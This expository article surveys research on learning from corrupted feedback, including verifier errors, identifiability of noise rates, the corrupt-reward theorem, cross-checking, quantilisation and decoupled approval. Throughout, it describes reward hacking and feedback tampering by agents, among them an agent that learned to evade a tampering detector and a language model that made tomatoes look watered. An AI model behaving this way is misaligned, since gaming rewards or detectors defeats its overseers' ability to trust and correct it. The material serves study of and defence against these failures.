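# Learning from corrupted feedback when the corruption function is unknown

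## What corrupted feedback is and what undoing it requires

Corrupted feedback differs, by some rule, from the score that the designers of a learning system want to give. Machine learning systems are trained to increase a score, which may come from a program that checks answers, a person who compares two texts, or a second model that grades the first. Any of these sources can make mistakes. If engineers know the rule behind the errors, they can often correct for it, but the problem is harder when nobody knows the rule.

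One simple case is the verifier that developers commonly use to train language models on mathematics problems. A verifier here is a small program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with an answer key. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four verifiers on rewrites of the key that were correct by construction, such as the same expression followed by a full stop or a line break. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. For one widely used verifier on its default settings, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures. Another verifier accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the key was 10,000 or more, but none when the key was smaller.

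In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule or trained model that chooses actions or writes responses. A *reward* is the number the policy receives for an outcome, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. When rewards arrive over many steps, a *value function* gives the total reward a policy can expect from a given situation onwards. For tasks without an answer key, developers often use *learning from human comparisons*, in which people pick the better of two responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their picks, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. With an answer key or a test suite, developers can train the policy directly on a verifier's scores, which is usually called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that a rule-based checker may treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes"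 as different answers.

The *true reward* is the score the designers intend an outcome to have, and the *observed reward* is the score the learner actually receives. The *corruption function* turns the true reward into the observed reward. It may be random and may differ between situations. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that what counts as true reward is a choice. If the designers care about valid reasoning, rewarding a right answer reached through flawed steps is an error, even though the checker compared the answers correctly.

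### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. An error is *random* if, given the true reward, it doesn't depend on the question or the response. For example, a verifier that reverses each verdict with 20% probability makes random errors. An error is *systematic* if it depends on a property of the question, the response or, when people give the feedback, the rater. In one of their experiments, the verifier gave no reward for correct answers written in English.

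Some systematic errors pass responses that should fail. Gupta and Joshi call a wrongful pass *exploitable* when the policy can produce whatever triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that behaviour. For example, if a verifier passes any response containing the word "Certainly", a language model can easily learn to begin that way. The tolerance that lets 10,001 through is also systematic, but whether a policy can exploit it depends on how often the policy gives an answer slightly off from a large correct one.

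The distinction between random and systematic errors matters for measurement as well as training. If errors are random, the share of wrong answers that pass and the share of right answers that fail stay constant as the policy changes. If errors are systematic, both shares can change, because the policy learns to avoid some error triggers and hit others.

### Why more data does not remove a bias

Suppose each observed reward is the true reward plus an error, and we average n observations of the same reward. The random scatter in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the average approaches the true reward plus b, the mean error. Unless b is zero, the average settles on the wrong value, and collecting more data reduces the scatter without removing b.

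With a yes-or-no reward, even random errors carry a bias. A correct answer can only lose its reward by mistake, and a wrong answer can only gain one. Write FPR for the *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that the verifier passes, and FNR for the *false-negative rate*, the share of correct answers that it fails. Let the true reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer then has an expected observed reward of FPR, and a correct answer has 1 − FNR. The gap between the two is 1 − FNR − FPR, so a single line covers both cases:

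expected observed reward = FPR + J × true reward, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

J is the *signal factor*, which statisticians call Youden's index. It measures how much of the difference between good and bad remains in the observed reward. As *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains, the verifier is perfect at J = 1, its verdicts carry no information at J = 0, and below zero it is more likely to accept a bad answer than a good one.

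Averaged over many answers, the formula gives a pass rate of FPR plus J times the share of answers that are truly correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge (a language model that grades answers) with an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.1. Its pass rate overstates a model's true accuracy when that accuracy is below 75% and understates it when it is above. At a true accuracy of 50%, the expected pass rate is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 60%. Grading a million answers instead of a thousand would reduce the standard error from about 1.5 points to about 0.05 points, but the estimate would still centre on 60%.

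A learner may not need the true accuracy, though. Many training methods sample several responses to the same question and subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward. Gupta and Joshi observe that this subtraction removes the constant FPR and leaves the learning signal multiplied by J. If the errors are purely random and J is above zero, better responses still receive higher rewards on average, but the learner may not be able to tell from the observed rewards whether either condition holds.

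### One pass rate, several explanations

Take a verifier that passes 45% of a model's answers. The table gives four explanations, each worked out for 1,000 answers.

| Truly correct | FPR | FNR | J | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 225 | 225 | 450 |
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 450 | 0 | 450 |
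| 75% | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 225 | 225 | 450 |

The model may be right half the time, or it may be right a quarter of the time, with half of its rewards going to wrong answers. Grading another million answers would not help, since all four explanations predict the same 45%, which gives only one equation for three unknowns.

The property missing here is *identifiability*. A true reward is identifiable if, even with unlimited data, it is the only reward that fits both the data and the assumptions, up to harmless rescaling. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes the general problem for classification. The distribution of observed labels determines the distribution of true labels if the error rates are known. When the error rates are also unknown, many combinations of error rates and true distributions produce the same observations,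 so no method can recover both without a further assumption.

The last row of the table is the second row with "correct" and "wrong" exchanged. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) uses this kind of swap to show why unknown error rates leave the answer undetermined, and proves which assumptions determine it. One is that the labels are right more often than not, in a sense that for a yes-or-no reward means J is above zero. This rules out the swapped row. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) similarly requires, for any number of labels, that each observed label be more likely when it is the true one than when any other label is true.

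Their other assumption, mutual irreducibility, concerns the examples themselves. Neither the distribution of correct answers nor the distribution of wrong answers can be written as a mixture that contains some of the other. Roughly, some kinds of answer must be practically always wrong and others practically always right. The verifier's pass rate on the first then gives its FPR, and its pass rate on the second gives 1 − FNR. If the errors are random, a learner could find both by taking the lowest and highest pass rates across all kinds of answer.

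This solves the problem, but its assumptions must be taken on trust. Blanchard and colleagues prove that whenever the two observed distributions differ, exactly one explanation satisfies both conditions, so the corrupted data cannot contradict the assumptions. That explanation is also the one with the most label noise compatible with the observations. If the verifier is more accurate than this explanation implies, the method will overestimate the verifier's error rate.

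### What a calibration set adds

A *calibration set* consists of examples for which both the true label and the corrupted feedback are known. In the 45% case, it lets us calculate the share of correct answers. Suppose people mark 100 answers correct and 100 wrong, and the verifier passes 80 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Then FPR is 0.1, FNR is 0.2, and solving the formula for the share of correct answers gives (0.45 − 0.1) / 0.7, or 50%. If the verifier had passed 90 and 30 instead, the share would be (0.45 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 25%.

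The two kinds of information must come from the same examples. Knowing separately that half of the answers are correct and that 45% pass is not enough to determine the error rates, because an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 0.1 fit those totals just as well as an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2. The calibration set may, however, contain a different share of correct answers from the data that needs correcting, as long as the errors depend only on whether an answer is correct.

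With 200 calibration labels and enough graded answers to make the pass rate exact, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% interval of roughly 7 points either side of 50% in the first case, and between 11 and 12 points either side of 25% in the second. These intervals are narrow enough to tell the two cases apart. Only more calibration labels, not more unlabelled answers, would narrow them further.

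The correction's weak point is that it divides by J. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested judge models on two language models' answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. One judge had an estimated J of 0.38 on the first model's answers and only 0.09 on the second's, with an interval that included zero. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any mistake in the estimated rates about elevenfold. There is also a systematic error, because the judge's reliability depended on which model wrote the answer. A calibration set therefore identifies the corruption only for the kind of responses it contains. Reusing one model's calibration for both produced a comparison that confidently favoured the less accurate model.

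### When an inverse exists

An *inverse corruption estimate* is a learned rule that maps observed feedback back to an estimate of the true reward. Whether there is anything to learn depends on the *confusion matrix*, which gives the probability of each observed level for each true level. With two levels, its columns are (1 − FPR, FPR) for a wrong answer and (FNR, 1 − FNR) for a correct one. Its determinant is 1 − FPR − FNR, which is J again, so the matrix has an inverse exactly when J is not zero. A negative J is therefore no obstacle to someone who knows it, because a verifier that is reliably wrong carries as much information as one that is reliably right.

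van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, generalise this. They describe a corruption as a transition, a linear map from the distribution of clean data to the distribution of corrupted data, and call it *reconstructible* if a second linear map takes the corrupted distribution back to the clean one. There may be more observed outcomes than true ones. Labels that sometimes go missing, for example, have two true values and three observed ones. What destroys the inverse is a true level whose pattern of observed scores is a mixture of the patterns of other levels. If raters score good and excellent essays in just the same way, no processing of their scores will separate the two.

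Reconstruction works on averages and cannot repair an individual label. If random errors reverse each label with probability 0.2, and the loss (a penalty for bad predictions) is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one, then the corrected loss is −1/3 when the prediction matches the observed label and 4/3 when it does not. The average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−1/3) + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0 for a prediction that is truly right, and 1 for one that is truly wrong. A learner that minimises the corrected loss on corrupted data therefore minimises, on average, the real loss on clean data. The same inversion yields a corrected reward for reinforcement learning. Negative values like −1/3 are typical because the inverse matrix usually has negative entries, and a matrix with negative entries does not describe any physical process of flipping labels back.

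Learning from corrupted feedback takes more data than learning from clean feedback, even when the corruption is known exactly. van Rooyen and Williamson prove that reconstructible corruption preserves the usual 1/√n rate of learning but worsens the constant, and that no algorithm can avoid some penalty. Comparing their bounds suggests that labels reversed with probability 0.2 require about 1.7 to 1.8 times as much data as clean labels. At probability 0.45, the same comparison suggests a factor of at least 10 and perhaps 30.

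### Corruption that depends on more than the true reward

A single confusion matrix describes random errors. *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems* (Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson, 2023) classifies corruptions more broadly, by what they depend on and what they change. Either can be the label, the attributes of the example (here, the question and the response), or both. Random errors change the label and depend only on it, while systematic errors also depend on the attributes.

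Their worked example is about predicting reoffending. Courts observe rearrests, which miss some reoffences, and surveys of drug crime in the United States suggest that they miss more among white people than among black people. In the example, which uses invented rates, rearrest records miss 10% of black reoffenders and 20% of white ones, and no one is wrongly arrested. If half of each group reoffends, the records show 45% for black people and 40% for white people. Correcting both figures with the average miss rate of 15% gives about 53% and 47%, so the false difference remains. Removing it requires a separate matrix for each group, so someone must first know which attribute the errors depend on.

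Corruption can also affect the attributes, as when a rater sees a shortened version of the response. Iacovissi and colleagues show that corrupted labels alter only the loss function, so correcting the loss can be enough, while corrupted attributes also alter the set of prediction rules the learner is effectively choosing from. The journal version, by Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2026), gives correction formulas for this case too, but under a weaker definition of a correction than the classical one.

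When engineers know only that the corruption belongs to some family, van Rooyen and Williamson describe three approaches. With a small gold-standard sample, engineers can list candidate corruptions, train one predictor under each, and keep the predictor that does best on the sample. Without one, they can try to estimate the corruption from the corrupted data, under assumptions such as mutual irreducibility. Or they can look for a loss function that ranks decisions in the same order under every corruption in the family, so that the exact error rates no longer matter. This theory assumes that the corruption and the source of the data are fixed, but a policy's responses change during training. If the policy learns to start each response with "Certainly", a false-positive rate measured for the verifier beforehand no longer applies.

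## The corrupt reward problem: what cannot be learned and what cross-checking recovers

A learner that acts on its own feedback partly determines which errors it encounters, because training leads it to repeat whatever gets high reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues modeled this situation mathematically. They proved that no policy is guaranteed to do well without some assumption about the corruption, then looked for assumptions that would allow such a guarantee.

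"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" cites a real example from Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who trained an agent on a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored well even though the boat lost every race. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

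### The decision process and regret

The usual model in reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from only the current state and action. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function that may differ from state to state, and call the result a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the shower, the corruption function turns every true reward into 1. In a room where the sensor works, it leaves the reward unchanged. The agent always knows which state it is in, and a state's corruption never changes. But the agent doesn't know the true reward or the corruption function, so many different worlds may fit its observations.

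A policy's *regret* in a given world is the total true reward that the best policy for that world would collect, minus the total that this policy collects. Its *worst-case regret* is its largest regret over all the worlds the agent might be in, so it is low only if the policy's regret is low in each of them.

### Why every policy can fail

Suppose the robot can move freely between the shower, where it observes a reward of 1 per step, and the kitchen, where it observes 0.6. At least two different worlds fit these observations.

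| | True reward in shower | True reward in kitchen | Observed in shower | Observed in kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Mirror world | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

In the first world the shower's sensor is broken. In the mirror world the shower's true reward is 1, and the kitchen sensor shows 0.6 where it should show 0.4. If the robot spends k of its next 100 steps in the kitchen, its regret is 60 − 0.6k in the first world and 0.6k in the mirror world. These regrets add up to 60, so at least one is 30 or more. Splitting the time evenly gives 30 in both worlds, while always choosing the same room gives 0 in one and 60 in the other.

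The general proof uses the same pairing:

1. Take any world, with true reward r in a given state and corruption function C. Its mirror has true reward 1 − r in that state, and a corruption function that first turns x into 1 − x and then applies C.
2. The observed reward in the mirror is C(1 − (1 − r)), which is C(r), the same as in the original. Every policy therefore sees the same histories with the same probabilities in both worlds, and acts the same way in both.
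3. At each step the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If a policy collects a total of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror.
4. Let M be the highest total that any policy can collect in the original, and m the lowest. The policy with the lowest total in the original has the highest in the mirror, t − m.
5. Our policy's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G), or G − m, in the mirror. The sum is M − m, so the larger of the two is at least half of M − m.
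6. Now pick the world where M − m is largest. There, M − m is the greatest regret that any policy can suffer in any world. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half of that maximum.

Everitt and colleagues call this a No Free Lunch theorem and don't find it surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The theorem is the sequential counterpart of the swapped row in the table of pass rates above, where exchanging "correct" and "wrong" left the verifier's pass rate at 45%. The proof requires only that the set of possible worlds contain each world's mirror. An assumption about the corruption is therefore useful only if it excludes some of these mirrors.

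### Limiting how many states are corrupt

Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption is rare. Some states may be *safe*, meaning that the designers have made sure their rewards are correct, perhaps because the agent is back in the laboratory. At most q of the remaining *risky* states are corrupt. This excludes many mirrors, since the mirror of a world without corruption has a wrong reward in every state except those worth exactly one half. Everitt and colleagues reject the obvious alternative, that the observed reward is never far from the true one, because all their examples violate it. In the lagoon and the shower, the observed reward is close to the maximum and the true reward is zero.

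*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a newer alternative from Laidlaw and colleagues, which assumes only that the observed reward correlates with the true reward in the situations a reference policy encounters. According to the paper, the method built on this assumption has only a weak guarantee against the worst reward the assumption allows.

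Limiting the corruption is not enough for an ordinary learner to succeed. An agent that maximises observed reward still goes to the shower. A Bayesian agent that aims at the true reward starts with a probability for each possible world, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and chooses the actions with the highest expected true reward. It treats observed reward only as evidence, so a broken sensor does nothing to further its goal.

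Everitt and colleagues show that this agent can do just as badly even in an easy environment, where it can reach every state, stay in any state, and find many states with high true reward. For example, an environment might have ten risky states, with possible rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the agent settles on the state it expects to have the highest true reward, given its starting probabilities and the observed rewards. But it could observe the same rewards in a world where that state has a true reward of 0.1 and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, so the assumption holds with q = 2. The agent stays in its chosen state forever, because each visit gives the same observed reward, and it collects a true reward of 0.1 per step when it could have had 1. Its average regret is 0.9, or 1 − 1/n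 with n risky states.

This is again a worst-case result. No policy has less regret than the Bayesian one when regret is averaged over possible worlds, weighted by the agent's own starting probabilities. The Bayesian policy fails in the worlds where the state it prefers is corrupt. This can easily happen to an agent that seeks high observed reward, as in the boat race and the shower, where the corrupt states are the ones that attract it.

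### Observing a reward from somewhere else

The agent can observe a state's reward only while in that state, so the robot can learn the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, where the sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider *decoupled feedback*, in which an agent in one state may observe the reward of another. At each step the agent sees a randomly chosen state and the reward that state appears to have from the agent's current state, or a blank if the reward isn't visible from there. A corrupt state may distort everything the agent observes from it, while a state that isn't corrupt gives a correct reward or a blank.

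The smallest example has two states, s1 and s2, each with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one of the states is corrupt.

| Feedback | Observed from s1 | Observed from s2 | Possible true rewards (s1, s2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state shows only its own reward | s1 pays 0 | s2 pays 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Each state shows both rewards | s1 pays 0, s2 pays 1 | s1 pays 0, s2 pays 1 | (0, 1) |

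With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both observations to be wrong. The pair (0, 0) remains possible because s2 may be corrupt, and (1, 1) remains possible because s1 may be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the two viewpoints agree on both rewards. If the true rewards were anything other than (0, 1), both viewpoints would be corrupt. At most one is, so the agent can conclude that the true rewards are (0, 1).

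The general theorem requires each state's reward to be observable either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the first case, the agent uses the reward observed from the safe state. In the second, it takes a majority vote. For example, if at most three states are corrupt, at least four of any seven viewpoints show the true reward and form a majority. An agent that visits enough viewpoints then learns the true reward function exactly, and the Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero over time.

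The theorem guarantees a finite expected learning time, but not a practical one. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has seen every state from every viewpoint. For ten states, four actions and an expected journey of at most five steps between any two states, the bound is about 21 billion steps. An agent that explored more efficiently would need far fewer. The bound also requires a finite set of states that the agent can visit one by one, and Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when an agent must generalise to states it has never seen.

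### Which training methods allow cross-checking

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state has one viewpoint, itself. The conditions then hold only if there is no corruption at all.

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an agent infers the reward from the behaviour of a person who knows it. If the person turns left, what lies to the left is probably worth at least as much as what lies to the right. The choice gives the agent evidence about other states, but mostly those within a few steps, so the agent may have evidence from too few states to settle a given state's reward by a vote. Researchers had disagreed about whether such agents are vulnerable to corrupted feedback, and some argued that they are not, because they use their observations only as evidence and have no incentive to corrupt them.

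Everitt and colleagues answer with a counterexample based on a cooperative version of the method, in which a human and an agent act together. The agent can go to either of two states or let the human's action influence the move. In the second state, the agent always sees the human choose the action associated with staying there, yet half of the time they end up in the first state. The human may want to stay and succeed only half the time, or may want to leave while the agent's perception is faulty in that state. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the agent can't distinguish them by observing the human in the first state, where the human's action has no effect on where they go. If the agent considers faulty perception less likely, it concludes that the human prefers the second state and stays there, which leads to maximum regret if that conclusion is wrong.

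Two other methods do better. An agent that learns values from stories can hear about almost any state from almost any other, so it can take a majority vote among the reports. In one version of *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully, and the agent can receive these evaluations in the laboratory, which serves as the safe state. Everitt and colleagues consider both methods reasonably realistic when the corruption comes from faults in the agent's senses, and they expect agents that combine several sources of feedback to be the safest.

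A careful evaluation helps an agent only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests this with language models. In its game, a source reports what two options pay. After the fourth round, the payouts may have swapped, or the source may have started to report the opposite of every result, and the model cannot tell these cases apart from the reports alone. The model then sees one verified result alongside the source's report for that round. Since a source that starts to lie keeps lying, this one comparison is enough to tell which case holds.

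Qwen2.5-72B recognised a lying source every time. But when nothing had changed, it called the honest source a liar in 38% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 26%. Both models got at least 96% of these cases right when the prompt stated what had happened, so the errors didn't come from failing to read the prompt. Nik Khah asked the models for a single letter with no written reasoning, and both models date from 2024, so the result doesn't carry over to newer models that reason before they answer. It does show that an agent can have sufficient evidence and still reject a sound reward channel.

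### Choosing at random among good-looking states

Cross-checking needs extra feedback, which may be hard or impossible to get. For an agent that has only observed rewards, Everitt and colleagues adapt *quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor. Their agent explores, lists all the states whose observed reward reaches some threshold δ, picks one of them at random, and stays there. A single corrupt state can easily trap an agent that always chooses the highest observed reward, but a random pick from a long list will usually avoid the few corrupt states on it.

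The guarantee depends on the length of the list. In the worst case all q corrupt states are on it and are worth nothing, while the others are worth exactly δ. The expected true reward is then δ times the share of the list that isn't corrupt. In an easy environment, at least a share 1 − δ of all states reaches the threshold. A high threshold promises a better reward from the good states but shortens the list, so that the corrupt states make up more of it. For N states, the best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), and the average regret is then at most

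1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the bound is about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for agents that settle on a favourite state. The bound rises to 0.36 if one state in 25 is corrupt, and to 0.69 if two of ten states are corrupt, which is not much better than the Bayesian agent's 0.9. Quantilisation is therefore worthwhile when corruption is rare and good states are common.

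Everitt and colleagues tested the quantilising agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. All other tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the agent with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and with a softmax version that favours actions with higher estimates but sometimes picks others. The table gives average rewards over 100 runs of a million steps each.

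| Agent | Observed reward, four goals | True reward, one goal | True reward, two goals | True reward, four goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.657 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

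With four goals, Q-learning and the quantilising agents earned similar observed reward, but Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents' true reward varied widely between runs, because a run that landed on a goal did well while one that landed on the corrupt tile earned almost nothing. With two or four goals, the standard deviation between runs was between 0.32 and 0.45.

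With one goal, all three thresholds admit the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt one, so an even choice between them should give about 0.45. The actual averages ranged from 0.378 down to 0.049, so something other than the random choice must have influenced where the agents ended up. With two and four goals, the results are closer to the 0.60 and 0.72 that an even choice predicts.

Most real tasks don't let an agent stay in one good state. Everitt and colleagues define a more general version that samples from policies that get their reward from different states, but they say it is impractical because it requires estimating the value of every fixed policy. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they speculate that an agent willing to give up 20% of its observed reward could choose among many winning policies.

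The gap between observed and true reward also appears when language models play such games. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a different set of safety gridworlds into text. In a tomato-watering task, where an agent can make dry tomatoes look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a true reward of 3.41, without any training on the task. The gap widened when they trained smaller open models on the observed reward. The untrained models' low true rewards may be partly due to the prompts, which gave no goal. Telling one model to complete laps in a boat-race task raised its true reward from −9 to 22, but another model reached 48 without that instruction.

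### Detecting corruption by its spikes

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, found another assumption under which an agent can learn without extra feedback. They assume that the true reward is smooth, meaning that the rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between the states, and that corrupt rewards stand out from those around them. In one of their grids, a corner cell shows 11 while the cells beside it show 7 and 6. Neighbouring cells are 1 apart, so both differences are larger than smoothness allows.

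When two states break the rule, that alone doesn't show which one is corrupt. Mancuso and colleagues therefore require that each corrupt state conflicts more with the clean states than any clean state conflicts with all states together. Their algorithm ranks the states from most to least conflict with the rest, then marks each in turn as corrupt until it reaches one that doesn't conflict with any unmarked state. The requirement puts all corrupt states at the top of the list. Each of them conflicts with some clean state, so the algorithm marks it. Once they are all marked, the remaining states don't conflict with each other, so the algorithm stops.

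The agent then replaces each corrupt reward with the lowest value that smoothness allows, given the clean states. The corner cell has a neighbour worth 7 at distance 1, so its true reward must be at least 6, which is its actual value. If some optimal policy avoids all corrupt states, training on these values leads to an optimal policy.

Mancuso and colleagues tested this on two five-by-five grids. An agent trained on the corrupted rewards collected an observed reward of 73 but a true reward of 48. With the detection algorithm, the agent collected a true reward of 64, the same as an agent trained on the true rewards. It needed about twice as many episodes: 57,000 instead of 31,410 on one grid, and 94,380 instead of 45,310 on the other. The optimal route on the second grid runs through corrupt cells, which is slightly outside the method's guarantee, but the method still worked.

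The trusted information in this approach is the distance measure, which someone has to supply at the right scale. If the distances are too short, genuine changes in reward look corrupt, and if they are too long, real corruption goes undetected. A fault that inflates rewards across a whole region, with the inflation rising gradually towards the middle, would leave no spike to detect. Learning the distance measure from experience was left to future work.

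### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with the 2017 paper, turns decoupled feedback into a method for neural networks. It covers agents that can *tamper* with their feedback, for example by pressing a button that raises their score. A supervisor gives *approval*, a number for how good an action would be in the current situation, including its long-term consequences. The agent can therefore be short-sighted and prefer the actions with the highest approval.

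If the agent asks for approval of the action it is taking, an action that tampers with the feedback also inflates its own score. With *decoupled approval*, the agent instead draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and the training update uses only the feedback on the second.

This works for a particular class of corruption functions, which Uesato and colleagues call *additive and query-independent*:

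observed approval = true approval of the queried action + an offset that depends on the state the agent reaches.

The offset can be any size, but it must be the same whichever action the agent asks about. In one example, the desired action deserves an approval of 1 and the tampering action 0, but tampering adds 10 to the feedback. An agent that asks about the action it takes observes 1 for the desired action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent chooses the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, and tampers with probability p. On average it observes 1 + 10p when it asks about the desired action and 10p when it asks about tampering, a difference of 1 for every p.

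The proof is similar for *policy gradients*, a family of methods that adjust each action's probability in proportion to its reward. Because the agent draws its two actions independently, the offset's average contribution to the update is the average offset times the average gradient of the queried action's log-probability. That second average is zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to one, so the expected update is the same as with uncorrupted approval. Subtracting a group average removes a constant false-positive rate in a similar way.

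Uesato and colleagues' version of Q-learning needs an additional correction. At each step, the agent independently draws the action it takes and the action it asks about, but both draws depend on a policy that changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent tampers more and asks about tampering more, so tampering receives a disproportionate share of the inflated answers. They fix this by giving larger updates to actions that the agent rarely asks about. In the two-action example, 98% of runs with the correction favoured the desired action most of the time, compared with 15% without it.

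They tested the methods in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and can unlock a door to reach a large one. The feedback is the distance between two blocks in this world, which the agent can push or throw. The approval came from a network trained on the true reward, and it took no account of tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
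| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training directly on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

With policy gradients, decoupling cut tampering to 6%. The agent trained on the true reward tampered at the same rate, presumably by bumping into the blocks by accident, since it has no reason to tamper. With Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%, still twice the rate of the true-reward agent. But most of the improvement over standard training came from short-sighted approval alone. An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't seek out the blocks, though it will exploit them if it passes by. *MONA* (2025) later proposed combining short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval to reduce multi-step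 reward hacking.

In a second task, where the supervisor penalised tampering, agents trained on approval rarely tampered, whether or not decoupling was used. The clearest evidence for decoupling itself comes from 1,000 small, randomly generated problems that satisfied the assumption about offsets. The decoupled agent reached at least 80% of the supervisor's return in all 1,000, while the agent that asked about its own actions did so in 35% of them.

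Uesato and colleagues also tried the more obvious remedy of detecting tampering and punishing it. They trained a detector that flagged every episode in which an earlier agent tampered. A new agent trained against this detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes. It exploited an error in the detector that appeared only when an agent had an incentive to find it.

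Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about offsets is strong. It fails if an action can raise approval specifically for itself. For example, if an assistant persuades its user that flattery is helpful, only the user's answers to questions about flattery change. The offset then depends on the question and no longer cancels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method still works if the agent's policy takes such actions rarely enough, but they have not proved it.

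### When every viewpoint shares the error

Cross-checking exposes a fault that depends on where the agent is. If a broken sensor in the shower distorts what the robot observes there, asking about the shower from the kitchen reveals the discrepancy. It doesn't help when the error is the same wherever the agent asks. If a supervisor overrates any room that looks tidy, regardless of what is in the cupboards, the robot can ask about the living room from seven places and get the same inflated score each time, so a majority vote will also be wrong.

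In the model, a viewpoint is corrupt if any reward observed from it is wrong. A single consistent misjudgement therefore makes every viewpoint corrupt, including the laboratory, and violates the assumption that at most q states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, an agent cannot tell a world with no corruption from one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way. They consider the limit on corrupt states natural for faulty senses, but suggest that irrational or mistaken supervisors need a different analysis.

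Decoupled approval has the same weakness, because the offsets cancel but the supervisor's opinion of each action remains. If the supervisor prefers the worse action, the agent will learn to prefer it too. The method may make such mistakes more likely, since the supervisor has to judge actions whose results nobody sees. Combining sources, as Everitt and colleagues recommend, helps to the extent that the sources make different mistakes. Asking one supervisor the same question many times and voting over the answers removes occasional slips but not a consistent bias. A similar impossibility theorem applies when the agent has to infer the reward from a person's behavior, with the person's unknown irrationality in place of the faulty sensor.

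## Inferring a person's reward when their irrationality is unknown

People's actions are also feedback about what they want, and their mistakes corrupt that feedback. Someone who stops for a doughnut every evening on the way to the gym may like doughnuts more than exercise, or may keep giving in to a temptation they would rather resist. To tell which explanation is right, an observer needs to know how this person's preferences lead to their actions.

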